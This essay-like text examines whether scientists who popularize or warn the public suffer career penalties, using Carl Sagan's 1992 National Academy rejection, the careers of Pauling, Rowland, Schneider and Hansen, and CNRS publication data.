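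Benford was repeating what others had told him, and he admits that rumours were circulating. If he was right, the people best able to judge Sagan's papers wanted him elected, while people who knew him mainly from television did not. We'd expect this if scientists infer weak research from visibility, since that inference is most persuasive to those who haven't read the work. It also fits badly with Diamond's suggestion that astronomy is one of the fields that tolerate popularizers poorly.

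Particle physicists might have turned down a planetary scientist anyway. In 1987 the academy rejected Samuel Huntington, a Harvard political scientist who was then president of the American Political Science Association. *NAS Rejects Huntington For Second Straight Year* (Barron) reported that Huntington, like Sagan, had received enough votes by mail but lost after a challenge and a floor fight. Members had spent more than a year debating whether his work was scientific and whether social science belonged in the academy. So scientists from one field could block another field's candidate even when he had no television series. Huntington may well be the one other case that Diamond remembered.

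Sagan's personality may also have counted against him. One friend told the *Los Angeles Times* columnist that he had "a supreme ego", and the columnist thought he sometimes treated people who disagreed with him as though they had crawled out from under a rock. Six people who had known Sagan rated him on 40 pairs of adjectives for Shermer and the social scientist Frank Sulloway, who compared the ratings with a database of 7,276 people. He scored very high on conscientiousness and strikingly low on agreeableness. Six raters is a small sample, but their answers agreed well.

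Scientists can dislike an arrogant colleague whether or not he is famous, so any votes Sagan lost for arrogance wouldn't support the Sagan effect. But a particle physicist would have known Sagan's personality mostly from television. *Cosmos* had many long close-ups of him gazing rapturously into the void, which friends and critics considered its biggest flaw. A viewer who found these insufferable was reacting to his personality and his popularizing at once. The astronomers had to put up with him in person and, by Benford's account, voted for him, which suggests that his manners alone weren't enough to defeat him.

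The most direct testimony that the Academy rejected Sagan because of his popularity is weak, since it comes from one unnamed person at the meeting. According to Gizmodo's *Why Was Carl Sagan Blackballed from the National Academy of Sciences?*, this person said Sagan was rejected for doing so much television, which colleagues regarded as "fluff". American Scientist's *Carl Sagan, Carl Sagan* (2000), a review of the two biographies, also attributes the rejection to distaste for his popularizing, and calls the decision parochial and mean-spirited.

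At least one member, F. A. Cotton, objected in public to this kind of talk. He had belonged to the academy for more than 30 years and had taken an active part in its meetings. In *Promoting Science*, a 1997 letter to a science newspaper, he doubted that even one member would be "enough of a curmudgeon" to deny that Sagan's popularizing was brilliant and enormously valuable. He may have been right, but that is compatible with the belief claim, because someone can think *Cosmos* a great service to the public and still assume that the man who made it was no longer a serious researcher.

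### Nuclear winter and the oil fires

By 1992 Sagan had also given people political reasons to dislike him. Ten years earlier Pollack and three other atmospheric scientists, Richard Turco, Brian Toon and Thomas Ackerman, had been studying how dust affects climate, starting with storms on Mars and the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs. They realised that smoke would have a much greater effect, and that smoke from as few as 100 burning cities could severely cool the whole planet if it reached the stratosphere. Turco and Toon flew to Cornell to recruit Sagan. They wanted his help with the science and against objections within NASA, where Toon and Pollack worked, to research with such political implications. The five published their paper on nuclear winter, which became known as TTAPS from their initials, in *Science* in late 1983.

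Sagan then took up the cause. He argued that the findings made nuclear war obsolete, debated the physicist Edward Teller before members of Congress, and led a delegation to the Pope. At a meeting of the team planning the cameras for the Galileo mission to Jupiter, he said he had enjoyed himself but would have to drop out. He explained that he was now busy full-time "saving the world from nuclear war", and the others accepted this as a good reason.

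*National Review* called nuclear winter a fraud and put "Flat-Earth Sagan Falls off the End of the World" on its cover. Teller later told Davidson that Sagan was "a nobody" who had never done anything worthwhile. Morrison writes in his academy memoir of Sagan that the disputes may have helped end the Cold War, as Sagan believed, but also made Sagan many enemies. By the end of the 1980s, Morrison writes, Sagan was a controversial political figure.

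Many of these enemies, including the Reagan White House, the Pentagon and the editors of *National Review*, had no vote in the academy. Morrison doesn't say how many of the enemies were scientists, and neither Diamond nor Benford lists nuclear winter among the objections that members raised. But a member who opposed Sagan's politics would have been wise to talk about his research instead, so its absence from their accounts is only weak evidence that it didn't influence members.

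The timing is suggestive but doesn't settle the matter either. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences, a different honour society, elected Sagan in its astronomy section in 1978. He was already a regular guest on the *Tonight Show*, and *Newsweek* had put him on its cover the year before. His work on nuclear winter came between that election and his failure to win election to the National Academy in 1992, but so did *Cosmos*, which made him several times more famous.

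Some scientists had a more respectable complaint about the campaign, which was that Sagan had overstated a result. According to American Scientist, he chose to play down the uncertainties of the early computer models so that he could lobby for arms reduction. If members voted against him for that reason, they were judging his scientific conduct, which is part of the purpose of an academy election.

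His warning about Kuwait gave them a much clearer example. In the autumn of 1990, Iraq threatened to set fire to the oil wells of occupied Kuwait. Sagan feared that the smoke would cause a small nuclear winter, ruining crops across Asia and threatening the world's food supply. Only Turco, of his four TTAPS co-authors, agreed. Pollack, Toon and Ackerman couldn't see how enough smoke would get into the stratosphere. Sagan went public anyway. He was careful to say only that nobody could show that the fires would not have major effects on climate, but newspapers reported this as a prediction of disaster.

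The wells burned from January 1991. The smoke blackened the sky over most of Kuwait but had no effect on the climate. Morrison calls the episode Sagan's most serious scientific blunder and writes that it damaged the credibility of nuclear winter as a whole. Toon and Pollack were especially disillusioned. Sagan had said only that an effect on the climate couldn't be ruled out, so the fires had not strictly refuted him, but that was hardly a defence. He had long used the same double negative about life on other planets, and it infuriated his critics, who thought it let him suggest outlandish things without asserting them.

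The academy voted the following year. At least one member probably had the oil fires in mind, though none of the accounts of the debate mentions them. Any vote Sagan lost over Kuwait would tell us little about the Sagan effect, because although his fame made the mistake much more public, his colleagues faulted him for a bad forecast that three of his own co-authors had doubted.

### How many votes did fame have to cost him?

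The several hundred Academy members who voted on Sagan didn't need to share a reason, though most writers on the vote have looked for a single one to explain his loss. Because election required a two-thirds majority, we can work out how important any one reason had to be.

If 300 members voted and split evenly, which is close to the result Morrison gives, Sagan got 150 votes and needed 200. His popularity therefore kept him out only if at least 50 of his 150 opponents would have supported the same scientist without the television series. Suppose 60 of them objected to his research, 50 to his television work and 40 to his politics. He would have been elected if his research had been better or, barely, if he had not made *Cosmos*, but staying out of politics would not have been enough. Two different explanations would then be correct, and a biographer who interviewed supporters of either one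 would have found good evidence for it.

These numbers are invented, and nobody outside the meeting knows the real ones. I think an honest tally would include all of these objections, and that a third of the opponents could plausibly have objected to Sagan's fame.

Because of the same rule, Sagan's rejection is not good evidence that scientists in general were united in contempt for him. About half of the members present voted to admit the most famous popularizer in the country after hearing him attacked. Under a simple majority, the result would have been too close to call.

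### Pollack and Gould

The ideal comparison would be a scientist with Sagan's research record and none of his fame. Pollack comes close. He co-wrote many of Sagan's best papers, as well as the nuclear winter paper, but was unknown to the public. Most planetary scientists assumed that the academy would eventually elect him. If it had, the contrast with its rejection of Sagan in 1992 would be some of the strongest evidence for a penalty.

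But Pollack died of cancer in 1994, before anyone had formally proposed him. This limited comparison slightly favours fame, since members nominated Sagan, the celebrity, first, though he was also older and had been Pollack's teacher. Morrison suspects that Pollack's case may have confused matters in 1992, presumably because members wondered which of the two deserved the credit for their joint work.

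The other co-authors' careers mainly help answer a narrower question, whether signing the warning was enough to ruin a scientist's reputation. It evidently didn't ruin Toon's, since Morrison described him around 2000 as a leading researcher on ozone depletion and the evolution of atmospheres. Toon had signed the same paper as Sagan but had not become its public face. This is consistent with the idea that campaigning harms a scientist's standing more than publishing does, though Toon's good reputation among atmospheric scientists doesn't show that he would have won a two-thirds vote of the academy, which he had not had to face.

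Gould's election is evidence against the idea that the academy simply shuts out celebrities. He was one of the best-known scientists in America, and wrote some 300 essays for *Natural History* as well as 479 scientific papers. He received 41 honorary degrees to Sagan's 23. The academy also elected Wilson and Diamond, who both wrote successful popular books. Diamond's explanation is that evolutionary biologists accept popularizers more readily than astronomers do, but astronomers apparently weren't the ones who kept Sagan out.

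Gould's election shows that fame does not automatically disqualify a scientist, but it is consistent with a smaller penalty. Suppose fame lowers every candidate's share of the vote by 15 percentage points. A candidate who would otherwise have received 85 percent still clears the two-thirds bar with 70, while one who would have received 70 percent gets 55 and loses. The same penalty changes the result only for the second candidate. If Sagan's research made him a borderline candidate, a moderate penalty would show in his result.

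He is also a misleading person to generalize from, because scientists remember him for being rejected. Nobody tells the story of the year the academy elected a famous palaeontologist without objection. Even a well-documented rejection can show only that a penalty is possible, not how often visible scientists face it, and Sagan's is not well documented.

The story may have done damage whether or not it was true. Diamond thought virtually every American scientist had heard of the rejection and could see what it meant for their own career. A young astronomer deciding in 1993 whether to write a popular book would have known that Carl Sagan made *Cosmos* and that the academy turned him down, but she would not have known about the particle physicists or looked up the two-thirds rule.

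### The medal

Two years after the vote, the academy gave Sagan its Public Welfare Medal, awarded for extraordinary use of science for the public good. Sankaran, in *NAS Honors Sagan And 14 Other Science Achievers*, called it the academy's highest honour. Cotton considered it no less prestigious than membership, only different. Morrison thought it was perhaps partial compensation.

The 1994 medal shows that the academy was willing to honour a popularizer conspicuously, and Morrison notes that it recognised Sagan's research as well. But it does not prove that the academy had nothing against popularizers, because the medal was for public service. A member who considered Sagan a great communicator but a lesser scientist could have voted against him in 1992 and still approved of the medal.

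Sagan played down his troubles. When he heard about the vote he said he wasn't surprised, according to Gizmodo, though both Morrison and Benford write that it hurt him. Not long before his death he attended an academy meeting on how scientists and the media might work together, where Diamond remarked that colleagues often punish scientists who communicate well. In a fifteen-minute reply, Sagan said that other scientists had criticized him too, then paused and said that the disadvantages to him had mostly not been serious. Diamond sensed the members around him holding their breath, waiting for Sagan to mention the 1992 vote, but he never did.

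Sagan was with the people who had rejected him, so this may have been tact, but it was also a fair description of his career. He had spent nearly thirty years at a university that valued him, had served on the science teams of most of NASA's major planetary missions, and had kept publishing until the end of his life. The vote denied him one honour, but he had many others.

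## Careers of scientists who warned of catastrophe

Sagan both presented a television series and campaigned against nuclear war, so his career can't show how much warnings alone harm a scientist. Four other American scientists who warned the public of catastrophe offer a comparison. The chemist Linus Pauling warned about radioactive fallout from nuclear tests, and the chemist F. Sherwood Rowland warned about damage to the ozone layer. Stephen Schneider and James Hansen, who worked at the same NASA institute in New York, warned about climate change. All four lost something after they spoke out, but only Rowland clearly faced a long penalty from fellow scientists. Governments and employers did most of the damage to the other three.

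### Pauling and nuclear fallout

Pauling had about as much standing as a scientist can have. Many people consider him the greatest chemist of the twentieth century, according to *Linus Carl Pauling*, a National Academy of Sciences memoir (Dunitz, 1997). He used quantum mechanics to explain how atoms bond, and the academy elected him a member in 1933, when he was 32. In 1948 President Truman gave him the Presidential Medal for Merit for his wartime research.

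Soon after the bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945, Pauling began to lecture and write about the need to control atomic weapons. He also protested against the loyalty oaths required of public employees. The FBI took an interest in him, and in February 1952 the State Department refused him a passport for a Royal Society meeting on protein structure in London. Dunitz was there when the news arrived, and recalls that the scientists were outraged and took the refusal as an insult to all of them. The department let him travel later that year but turned him down again in the summer of 1954. It gave in that November after he won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry, because keeping him from the ceremony would have caused an international scandal. In the same period, government agencies cancelled his research contracts.

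The Academy of Achievement writes that Pauling lost friends, research funding and his job at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) because he warned about radiation and campaigned against nuclear testing. The dates don't fit this account very well. He took up the issue of fallout in March 1954, after an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll, but the State Department had already kept him from a meeting in London. The department was punishing him for his politics in general, as it did many other Americans in those years.

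More than 9,000 scientists signed the petition against nuclear testing that Pauling submitted to the United Nations in 1958, according to Oregon State University's *Biographical Note*. The Atomic Energy Commission accused him of vastly exaggerating the danger. But the commission also developed the bombs, and Dunitz doubts that its estimates were any more objective than its critics'. In 1960 a Senate subcommittee summoned Pauling to answer questions about Communist infiltration of the campaign. He asked for an open hearing and used it to lecture the senators on civil rights. A treaty against tests in the atmosphere took effect on 10 October 1963, and he won the Nobel Peace Prize the next day.

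A few days later Pauling announced that he was leaving Caltech, where he had been for more than forty years. The National Science Foundation attributes his departure to pressure from conservative administrators and trustees. According to Dunitz, though, some colleagues disliked that Pauling had turned much of his laboratory over to the chemistry of mental illness, and he was travelling so much that he saw less and less of his research group. In 1958 he gave up the department chairmanship, which he had held for more than twenty years, and came under pressure to hand over laboratory space to younger researchers. The lukewarm response to his Peace Prize disappointed him, but Dunitz thinks he may have intended to move anyway. Politics probably did damage his relations with Caltech, but he was not dismissed, and his colleagues would have wanted the space of any chemist who was rarely there and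 no longer did much chemistry.

Pauling's next years were unhappy. He had no stable position, physicists mostly ignored his theory of the atomic nucleus, and his 1970 book recommending large doses of vitamin C for colds annoyed doctors. Yet he didn't become an outcast. doc.surf's *Linus Pauling* lists a National Medal of Science in 1974, the academy's award in chemistry in 1979, and in 1984 the Priestley Medal, the highest honour of the American Chemical Society, which he had resigned from two decades earlier.

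### Rowland and the ozone layer

Rowland was the founding chair of the chemistry department at the University of California, Irvine. He had published about a hundred papers on "hot atoms", atoms that gain very high energy from nuclear reactions. In 1973 he and a postdoctoral researcher, Mario Molina, began to study what happened to chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then used in spray cans. They realised that because nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks CFCs down, the gases would drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would split off chlorine atoms. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, gives it to another oxygen atom, and can then react with another ozone molecule. In this way, one chlorine atom can destroy thousands of molecules of ozone, which shields the ground from ultraviolet light.

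F. Sherwood Rowland's wife used to ask him each day how the work was going. Once he trusted the calculations, he answered, "Good, but it might be the end of the world," according to *F. Sherwood Rowland* (Finlayson-Pitts, Blake and Ravishankara, 2022).

*Nature* published the paper in June 1974, and Rowland went on to support a ban. American sales of hairspray and deodorant containing CFCs soon collapsed, well before Congress banned them in 1978, according to Physics Today's *Frank Sherwood Rowland*. Many chemists responded by avoiding him. Finlayson-Pitts and colleagues write that his seminar invitations dried up for almost a decade and that few graduate students or postdoctoral researchers applied to work with him. The New Statesman (2012) attributes the shunning to his activism and says almost no university chemistry department would have him to speak. The Environmental Defense Fund, an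 American campaign group, repeats a report that none would. These accounts agree that the change was drastic, but none gives the number of invitations he received before it.

The chemical industry was hostile too. The trade magazine *Aerosol Age* accused Rowland and Molina of being KGB agents out to destroy capitalism, and no industry group invited Rowland to speak for twelve years. This isn't evidence about his scientific reputation, since he was trying to ban the companies' products. The universities' behaviour is harder to excuse. Departments might have lost interest in Rowland because he had moved from hot atoms into atmospheric chemistry, which barely existed as a field. But ozone was a national controversy, and a department that merely doubted his result could have invited him and argued with him. Some chemists did object on scientific grounds. James Lovelock, whose measurements of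 CFCs in the air had prompted the work, thought Rowland was going too far and called for some "British caution".

Yet chemists were also honouring Rowland. He won the Tolman Medal in 1976, the National Academy of Sciences elected him in 1978, and he received the Tyler Prize, a major environmental award, in 1983. These honours came before May 1985, when British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring. An academy report had supported his hypothesis in 1976, but nobody had yet shown clearly that the ozone layer was thinning.

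The academy that later rejected Sagan admitted Rowland four years into his campaign, while chemistry departments were refusing to hear him speak. Its members may have been rewarding his earlier research, or they may have been better judges of the new work than the average department. Departments also had reason to be careful, because inviting Rowland might have annoyed the chemical companies that hired many of their graduates. Someone who looked only at his honours would conclude that the warning had not harmed his career.

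Field studies in Antarctica soon confirmed that chlorine was the cause, and in 1987 governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol to phase out the gases. Rowland became president of the American Association for the Advancement of Science in 1992 and shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Molina and the Dutch chemist Paul Crutzen in 1995.

### Schneider and Hansen at NASA

Schneider was much more vulnerable than Pauling or Rowland. In July 1971, the year he finished his doctorate, he and Ishtiaque Rasool published a paper in *Science* on the cooling effect of dust and smoke in the air and the warming effect of carbon dioxide. They calculated that a fourfold increase in the particles could cool the planet enough to trigger an ice age. Schneider was then taking notes for senior scientists at a climate meeting in Stockholm. In NOAA's *Interview of Stephen H. Schneider* (2002), he recalled reporters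 pushing microphones in his face and asking when the ice age was coming. He told them the paper had not predicted one.

Rowland stopped receiving invitations, but Schneider and Rasool received angry ones from scientists who wanted them to come and explain a paper they considered irresponsible. Robert Charlson of the University of Washington, who had published the opposite result, told a graduate student to find an error in theirs. Schneider went to Seattle and argued his case, and Charlson conceded the point and took him out on his boat. This is Schneider's account, told with some relish, but it describes a scientific dispute rather than contempt for a scientist in the news.

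Schneider lost his job that September after writing a letter to the *New York Times*, in reply to a mining magazine's editor who had mocked environmental worries there. *Steve Schneider's first letter to the editor* (Schmidt, 2011) quotes the letter's mild conclusion that nobody yet knew whether warming or cooling would win, and that the world needed more research and better international cooperation. The newspaper printed the letter on 16 September with the name of Schneider's employer, NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies. The institute's director, Robert Jastrow, fired him by telephone while he was visiting the National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR) in Colorado.

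According to Schneider, Jastrow was angry that a member of his staff had used the institute's name without his permission, but had no complaint about the letter's content. Jastrow wrote to the *Times* himself, so he can't have disapproved of publicity as such. Rasool telephoned an official at NASA headquarters, who rang Jastrow to congratulate him on employing people who wrote such good letters. About four hours after he was fired, Schneider had a job again, this time paid through Columbia University.

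NCAR turned down his application in 1970 but hired him in 1972. Hulme, in *My 2009 ‘Climate Book of the Year’*, attributes the offer to the ice age controversy. He had also impressed two of the centre's senior scientists in Stockholm, so the controversy may not have been the main reason, but it evidently didn't stop the centre from hiring him.

Some of Schneider's new colleagues were less welcoming. Late in 1972 the *Times* quoted a joke from one of his talks, that everybody was now doing something about the weather but nobody was talking about it. When he got back to Colorado, he found the clipping on the wall of the weather map room with an anonymous note reading "BULLSHIT", according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Stephen Schneider* (2010). Hansen later recalled that some colleagues also criticized the time he spent with reporters. These incidents are small, but they are the most direct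 evidence in Schneider's career that peers disliked his visibility itself.

Stephen Schneider's public work on climate did no obvious harm to his scientific career. He became a senior scientist at the National Center for Atmospheric Research in 1980 and a professor at Stanford in 1992, and the National Academy of Sciences elected him a member in 2002 (Santer and Ehrlich 2014, *Stephen Schneider*). By then he had written popular books on climate and advised several presidents' administrations.

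In the American Institute of Physics' *Interview of James Hansen* (2000), Hansen described himself as the opposite of Sagan, with no interest in communicating and no talent for it. He became director of the Goddard Institute in 1981. That August, he and six colleagues published a paper in *Science* projecting that carbon dioxide would noticeably warm the planet. A few days before it came out, he sent a copy to Walter Sullivan, a science reporter at the *New York Times*, whose story about it ran on the front page.

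Hansen believed the publicity had cost him research money. NASA had declined to renew the grant that paid for his climate work, and an official at the Energy Department had promised to take over the funding. The department then replaced the official, held a workshop that seemed to Hansen intended to dispute how serious the problem was, and gave him no money. All Our Yesterdays' *New York Times front page story costs climate scientists their jobs* (2022) says the department withdrew his funding and five people lost their jobs. But by Hansen's account, he had never received any money from the department.

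The front-page story can't have helped Hansen's request for money, but the department might have refused him anyway because its carbon dioxide programme was shutting down. The programme ran only from 1978 to 1981, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Climate Change in the 70s*, and Hansen said that Congress held his first hearing, in 1982, partly to stop the department from abandoning this kind of research.

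Other scientists also attacked Hansen. The Energy Department programme's chief scientist criticized the paper in *Science*. Rasool, who had helped Hansen get his job, wrote an attack so personal that *Science* kept rejecting it. In it, he accused Hansen's team of using the issue to raise money. Schneider eventually published the piece in *Climatic Change*, which he edited. Schneider had also been critical when Sullivan rang him for a comment. Yet Sullivan wrote in his article, which Grist reproduces, that the paper acknowledged most of its uncertainties.

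Ten years earlier, Rasool had rescued Schneider after a letter to the same newspaper and told him he'd done nothing wrong. Rasool evidently objected to what Hansen had said, or to what he took to be Hansen's motives, rather than to scientists appearing in the press.

In 1988, during a very hot summer, Hansen told a Senate committee that the Earth was getting warmer, and television carried the story. The White House budget office altered his written testimony for another hearing in May 1989. Hansen had heard that people in the administration were furious with him, but a Republican senator, John Heinz, defended him to the president's chief of staff. Hansen was elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 1996 and kept his post until 2013.

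### Seniority, confirmation and policy

| | Position on speaking out | Clearest loss | Who imposed it | Elected to the academy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pauling | Department chair, 1945 | Passport, 1952 and 1954 | US government | 1933 |
| Schneider | Postdoctoral researcher, 1971 | Job, for about four hours | His director | 2002 |
| Rowland | Professor and former chair, 1974 | Seminar invitations, for almost a decade | Chemistry departments | 1978 |
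| Hansen | Institute director, 1981 | Promised research money (cause uncertain) | Energy Department | 1996 |

Seniority seems to have protected these scientists from losing their jobs, but not from being attacked. Jastrow could end Schneider's appointment with a telephone call because Schneider was a temporary researcher. Nobody could do that to Rowland, although his colleagues treated him far worse. Senior scientists may even attract more hostility, since a government or an industry has more to fear from them. Schneider was saved by a senior friend, Rasool, who knew whom to call at NASA. Without Rasool's help, Schneider might have left climate research at 26, and few people would now remember his letter.

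Being right helped Rowland. His invitations returned around the time of the Antarctic discovery, and he would hardly have won a Nobel Prize if CFCs had proved harmless. But he was elected to the academy seven years before that discovery, so not all his colleagues waited for confirmation. Pauling never got the same kind of confirmation. A cancer caused by fallout looks like any other, so nobody could identify the victims, and the test-ban treaty showed that he had won the political argument rather than the scientific one.

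Being wrong about cooling damaged Schneider less than one might expect. His result did not hold up, partly because his calculation had understated the greenhouse effect by about half. He published the correction himself within a few years and remained proud of doing so for the rest of his life. In the 1980s he also gave colleagues reason to doubt that he exaggerated for effect, when he and others at NCAR found that a nuclear winter would be much milder than Sagan's team had estimated, with summer cooling over land of 5–15°C rather than 25–30°C.

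Other scientists who gave such warnings kept their standing without retracting much. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), Paul Ehrlich forecast that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. Famine on that scale did not occur, but he kept his chair at Stanford and in 1990 shared the Crafoord Prize, one of the highest awards in ecology. Like Pauling, he had a strong research record that didn't depend on his forecasts.

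Whether a scientist called for a specific policy does not explain the losses well either. Rowland wanted a ban and suffered the worst treatment from his peers, which fits the idea that scientists punish advocates. But Pauling's demand for an end to nuclear testing was just as specific, and thousands of scientists signed it. Schneider had asked for little more than further research when Jastrow fired him. Hansen remembered an article that called Schneider a preacher and Hansen a witness, yet Hansen was the one whose testimony the White House altered. An administration that doesn't want to act on climate change has reason to dislike a scientist who says that the Earth is warming, whether or not he proposes a policy.

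Whom a warning threatens may matter more. Pauling's warning threatened the nuclear weapons programme, and the government retaliated against him. Chemists avoided Rowland, whose warning threatened an industry that employed many in their field. Four careers are too few to establish this, and the explanation is easy to fit to cases after the fact.

### The scientists nobody remembers

These four were far from typical. Two won Nobel Prizes in science, and all four became members of the National Academy of Sciences. This is partly because the evidence on Pauling, Rowland and Schneider comes from memoirs that the academy publishes only for its own dead members. A scientist who warned of catastrophe and whose colleagues kept him out would not have one. Friends or admirers wrote these memoirs, and they had little reason to ask whether a snub had been deserved.

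This selection can mislead in either direction. Histories of science are unlikely to mention a scientist who lost her post after a warning and left research, which makes speaking out look safer than it is. They are also unlikely to mention one who gave a warning, kept her job and annoyed nobody, which makes speaking out look more dangerous than it is. Scientists who decided to keep quiet are missing altogether, and nobody knows what would have happened to them if they had spoken.

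Suppose forty young scientists issue public warnings. Ten lose their posts and leave research. Five of the remaining thirty turn out to be spectacularly right, and biographers write about those five. The biographies would describe some hostile colleagues, a few lost grants and five distinguished careers. A reader might conclude that warners always recover, although a quarter of the forty did not. The biographies would read the same if only one scientist had left, so they cannot show how often warners lose their careers.

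## Publication and promotion records of scientists who engage the public

Jensen and colleagues used personnel files from the CNRS, the French national research organisation, to test whether scientists who popularize perform worse in research and whether they are penalized for popularizing. Among the thousands of scientists studied, those who popularized had slightly better publication records than those who didn't, and promotion committees seem to have treated them at least as well as colleagues with equal records. But most of the popularizers had done only a little of it, and hardly any can have been famous.

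### The CNRS files

The CNRS had about 11,000 scientists in virtually every field, and each had to file an annual report listing public outreach, industrial contracts and teaching. More than 90 percent filed on time. The reports avoid a common weakness of surveys about popularization, which is that scientists who popularize are more willing to respond. Using these reports, Jensen and colleagues counted scientists as active if they declared at least one act of popularization from 2004 to 2006. By that standard, 47 percent were active.

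Publication records were harder to get, because a database search for a common surname and an initial returns the papers of everyone who shares them. Jensen and colleagues began with the 8,750 scientists who had filed all three reports. They left out social scientists, whose work the database covers poorly, and particle physicists, for whom they had too few records. Of the remaining 6,900, they rejected anyone who seemed to have published a first paper before age 21 or after 30, or to average fewer than 0.4 or more than six papers a year. After they also dropped people with too many namesakes, 3,659 scientists remained.

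The 3,659 scientists closely resembled the 6,900 in age and rank, though the share of women fell from 30 to 25 percent, largely because women who had changed their names on marriage appeared to have started publishing late. Two of the exclusions could matter for the Sagan effect. The publication results leave out social scientists, who popularized more than anyone else at the CNRS. The rule about low output removed 121 names. Jensen and colleagues attributed these records to search errors, but the rule would also have removed a scientist who published almost nothing while appearing regularly on the radio.

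Scientists reported their own activities, and nobody checked the reports. Some may have hidden their popularizing from committees they thought would disapprove, or not bothered to list a school visit. Others may have exaggerated, though the annual report had little effect on their careers. Random omissions would make popularizers and non-popularizers look more alike than they were. Selective omissions could bias the comparison in either direction. For example, if the scientists with the weakest records were the most afraid to admit to popularizing, those who did report it would look stronger than popularizers as a whole.

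### Did popularizers publish less?

Jensen and colleagues compared the two groups mainly by h per career year:

| Field | Scientists | Did not popularize | Popularized | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life sciences | 1,275 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.002 |
| Chemistry | 848 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| Physical sciences | 669 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.04 |
| Engineering | 504 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| Earth sciences and astrophysics | 363 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.04 |

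The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the two groups were alike. Popularizers were ahead in all five fields, but in chemistry and engineering the gap could easily be due to chance. Even the clear gaps are small. Twenty years into a career, the average life scientist would have an h-index of about 16 if she popularized and 15 if she didn't. Popularizers also published slightly more papers a year (2.38) than the whole sample (2.28).

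Jensen and colleagues found that the weakest scientists were no more likely to popularize than others, which suggests that popularization is not a refuge for failed researchers. Among the quarter with the lowest h-index per career year, 39 percent popularized, compared with 41 percent of everyone else, a difference that could be chance. Among the quarter with the fewest papers per year, 36 percent popularized, compared with 43 percent of everyone else, a difference that is very unlikely to be chance.

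These rates can replace the invented ones in the earlier example of Bayes' rule, where peers believed that weak researchers popularized twice as often as strong ones. Take as strong the scientists with an h per career year above 1, who made up about a sixth of the sample. Of these, 44 percent popularized, against 37 percent of the rest, so the chance that a popularizer belongs to the top sixth is

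P(top sixth | popularizes) = (1/6 × 0.44) / (1/6 × 0.44 + 5/6 × 0.37) ≈ 0.19

Learning that a scientist popularizes should therefore raise a colleague's estimate from 17 percent to 19 percent, and learning that she doesn't should lower it to 15 percent. (These figures are approximate, since the two published rates don't quite average out to the 41 percent of the sample who popularized.) Colleagues who take popularizing as a sign of weak research are mistaken, because it is a slight sign of strong research. But the difference is so small that they would judge a scientist about as well by reading her papers and ignoring whether she popularizes.

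The pattern extends beyond France. Bentley and Kyvik (2011), in *Academic staff and public communication*, surveyed university staff in 13 countries, including Argentina, Germany, Malaysia and the United States. They counted the articles each person wrote for newspapers and magazines between 2005 and 2007. Only a minority had written any, but those people had published more research and held higher ranks than their colleagues in every country and academic field. Writing an article takes more work than answering a journalist's questions, so if popularizing seriously reduced research output, we might expect to see it here. However, Bentley and Kyvik measured output and rank, not the quality of the research.

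### Who popularizes, and for whom

Some kinds of popularization went with much better records than others at the CNRS:

| Activity | h per career year, took part | h per career year, did not | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press | 0.82 | 0.70 | below 0.001 |
| Radio and television | 0.81 | 0.70 | below 0.001 |
| Public lectures | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.02 |
| School talks | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.18 |
| Websites | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
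| Open days | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.11 |

Scientists can volunteer for an open day, but they usually appear in a newspaper because a journalist contacted them. Jensen and colleagues took this as evidence that journalists and institutions seek out the scientific elite. If colleagues dislike visibility, they should object most to the activities with the largest audiences. Yet the scientists who did those activities had the best records, which fits poorly with the stereotype that popularizers are weaker scientists.

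The table mixes fields, though, and biologists have higher h-indices than engineers and also talk to the press more. Jensen and colleagues therefore used logistic regression, which estimates how much each characteristic changes the odds of popularizing while the others stay fixed. They included age, sex, subfield, rank and h-index.

When Jensen and colleagues left rank out of the analysis, the h-index strongly predicted popularization in general, but it no longer did once they held rank constant. Rank did predict popularization, with senior scientists popularizing more than junior ones of the same age. Senior scientists also had higher h-indices, so popularizers appeared to be better published in the raw figures.

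The h-index had no overall effect on popularization, partly because popularization combines activities that attract different people. Compared with another scientist of the same age, rank and subfield, one with an h-index ten points higher had about 1.45 times the odds of appearing in the press, but the odds of taking part in open days were lower by more than a quarter.

Rank might matter so much for several reasons. Senior scientists can speak for an institution, while junior researchers mostly speak for themselves. Jensen and colleagues cite a study of a French physics laboratory by the sociologist Terry Shinn, who noticed that junior staff spent their time on particular experiments while senior staff worked out how the results fitted into larger theories and kept up contacts outside the laboratory. The senior staff's work is better preparation for a public lecture. Senior scientists also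 usually have a team that continues the research while they give talks.

Publication counts are a weaker test of whether popularizing takes time from research when a director's name goes on his team's papers, because he can spend a month filming without any visible effect on his record. Sagan may also have benefited from this, since his students and colleagues led most of his papers.

### Selection and reverse causation

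Visibility could damage scientists' research even though visible scientists have better records than their colleagues. Suppose journalists pick scientists who would otherwise score 0.90 per career year, and press work then lowers their score to 0.82. They would still be well ahead of everyone else's 0.70, and a comparison like the one at the CNRS would not reveal the damage. I doubt the damage is that large, but these figures can't rule it out.

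Newer evidence that newspapers select successful scientists comes from Germany. *Professors in the media* (Heiberger, Hofstra and Unger, 2025) followed 2,207 social science professors over time and linked their publication records to 26,729 items in the printed press. It covers the kind of scholars whom the French publication data left out. Professors with stronger reputations were more likely to appear, as were those who had appeared before, and the effect of earlier appearances was stronger for men than for women. Because earlier coverage makes further coverage more likely, a professor's fame can grow after the research that first justified it has slowed down, which may explain some of the "washed up" stereotype.

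Demand also affects how much scientists in a whole field popularize. A cell biologist, for example, may stay out of the press for her whole career because nobody asks her. In *A statistical picture of popularization activities and their evolutions in France*, Jensen followed 7,086 CNRS scientists from 2004 to 2009, while the number of popularization actions rose by about 60 percent. The rise was steep in fields that had become subjects of public controversy or advocacy, such as brain research and nanomaterials. The new popularizers resembled the existing ones in age, sex and rank, and differed mainly in what they studied.

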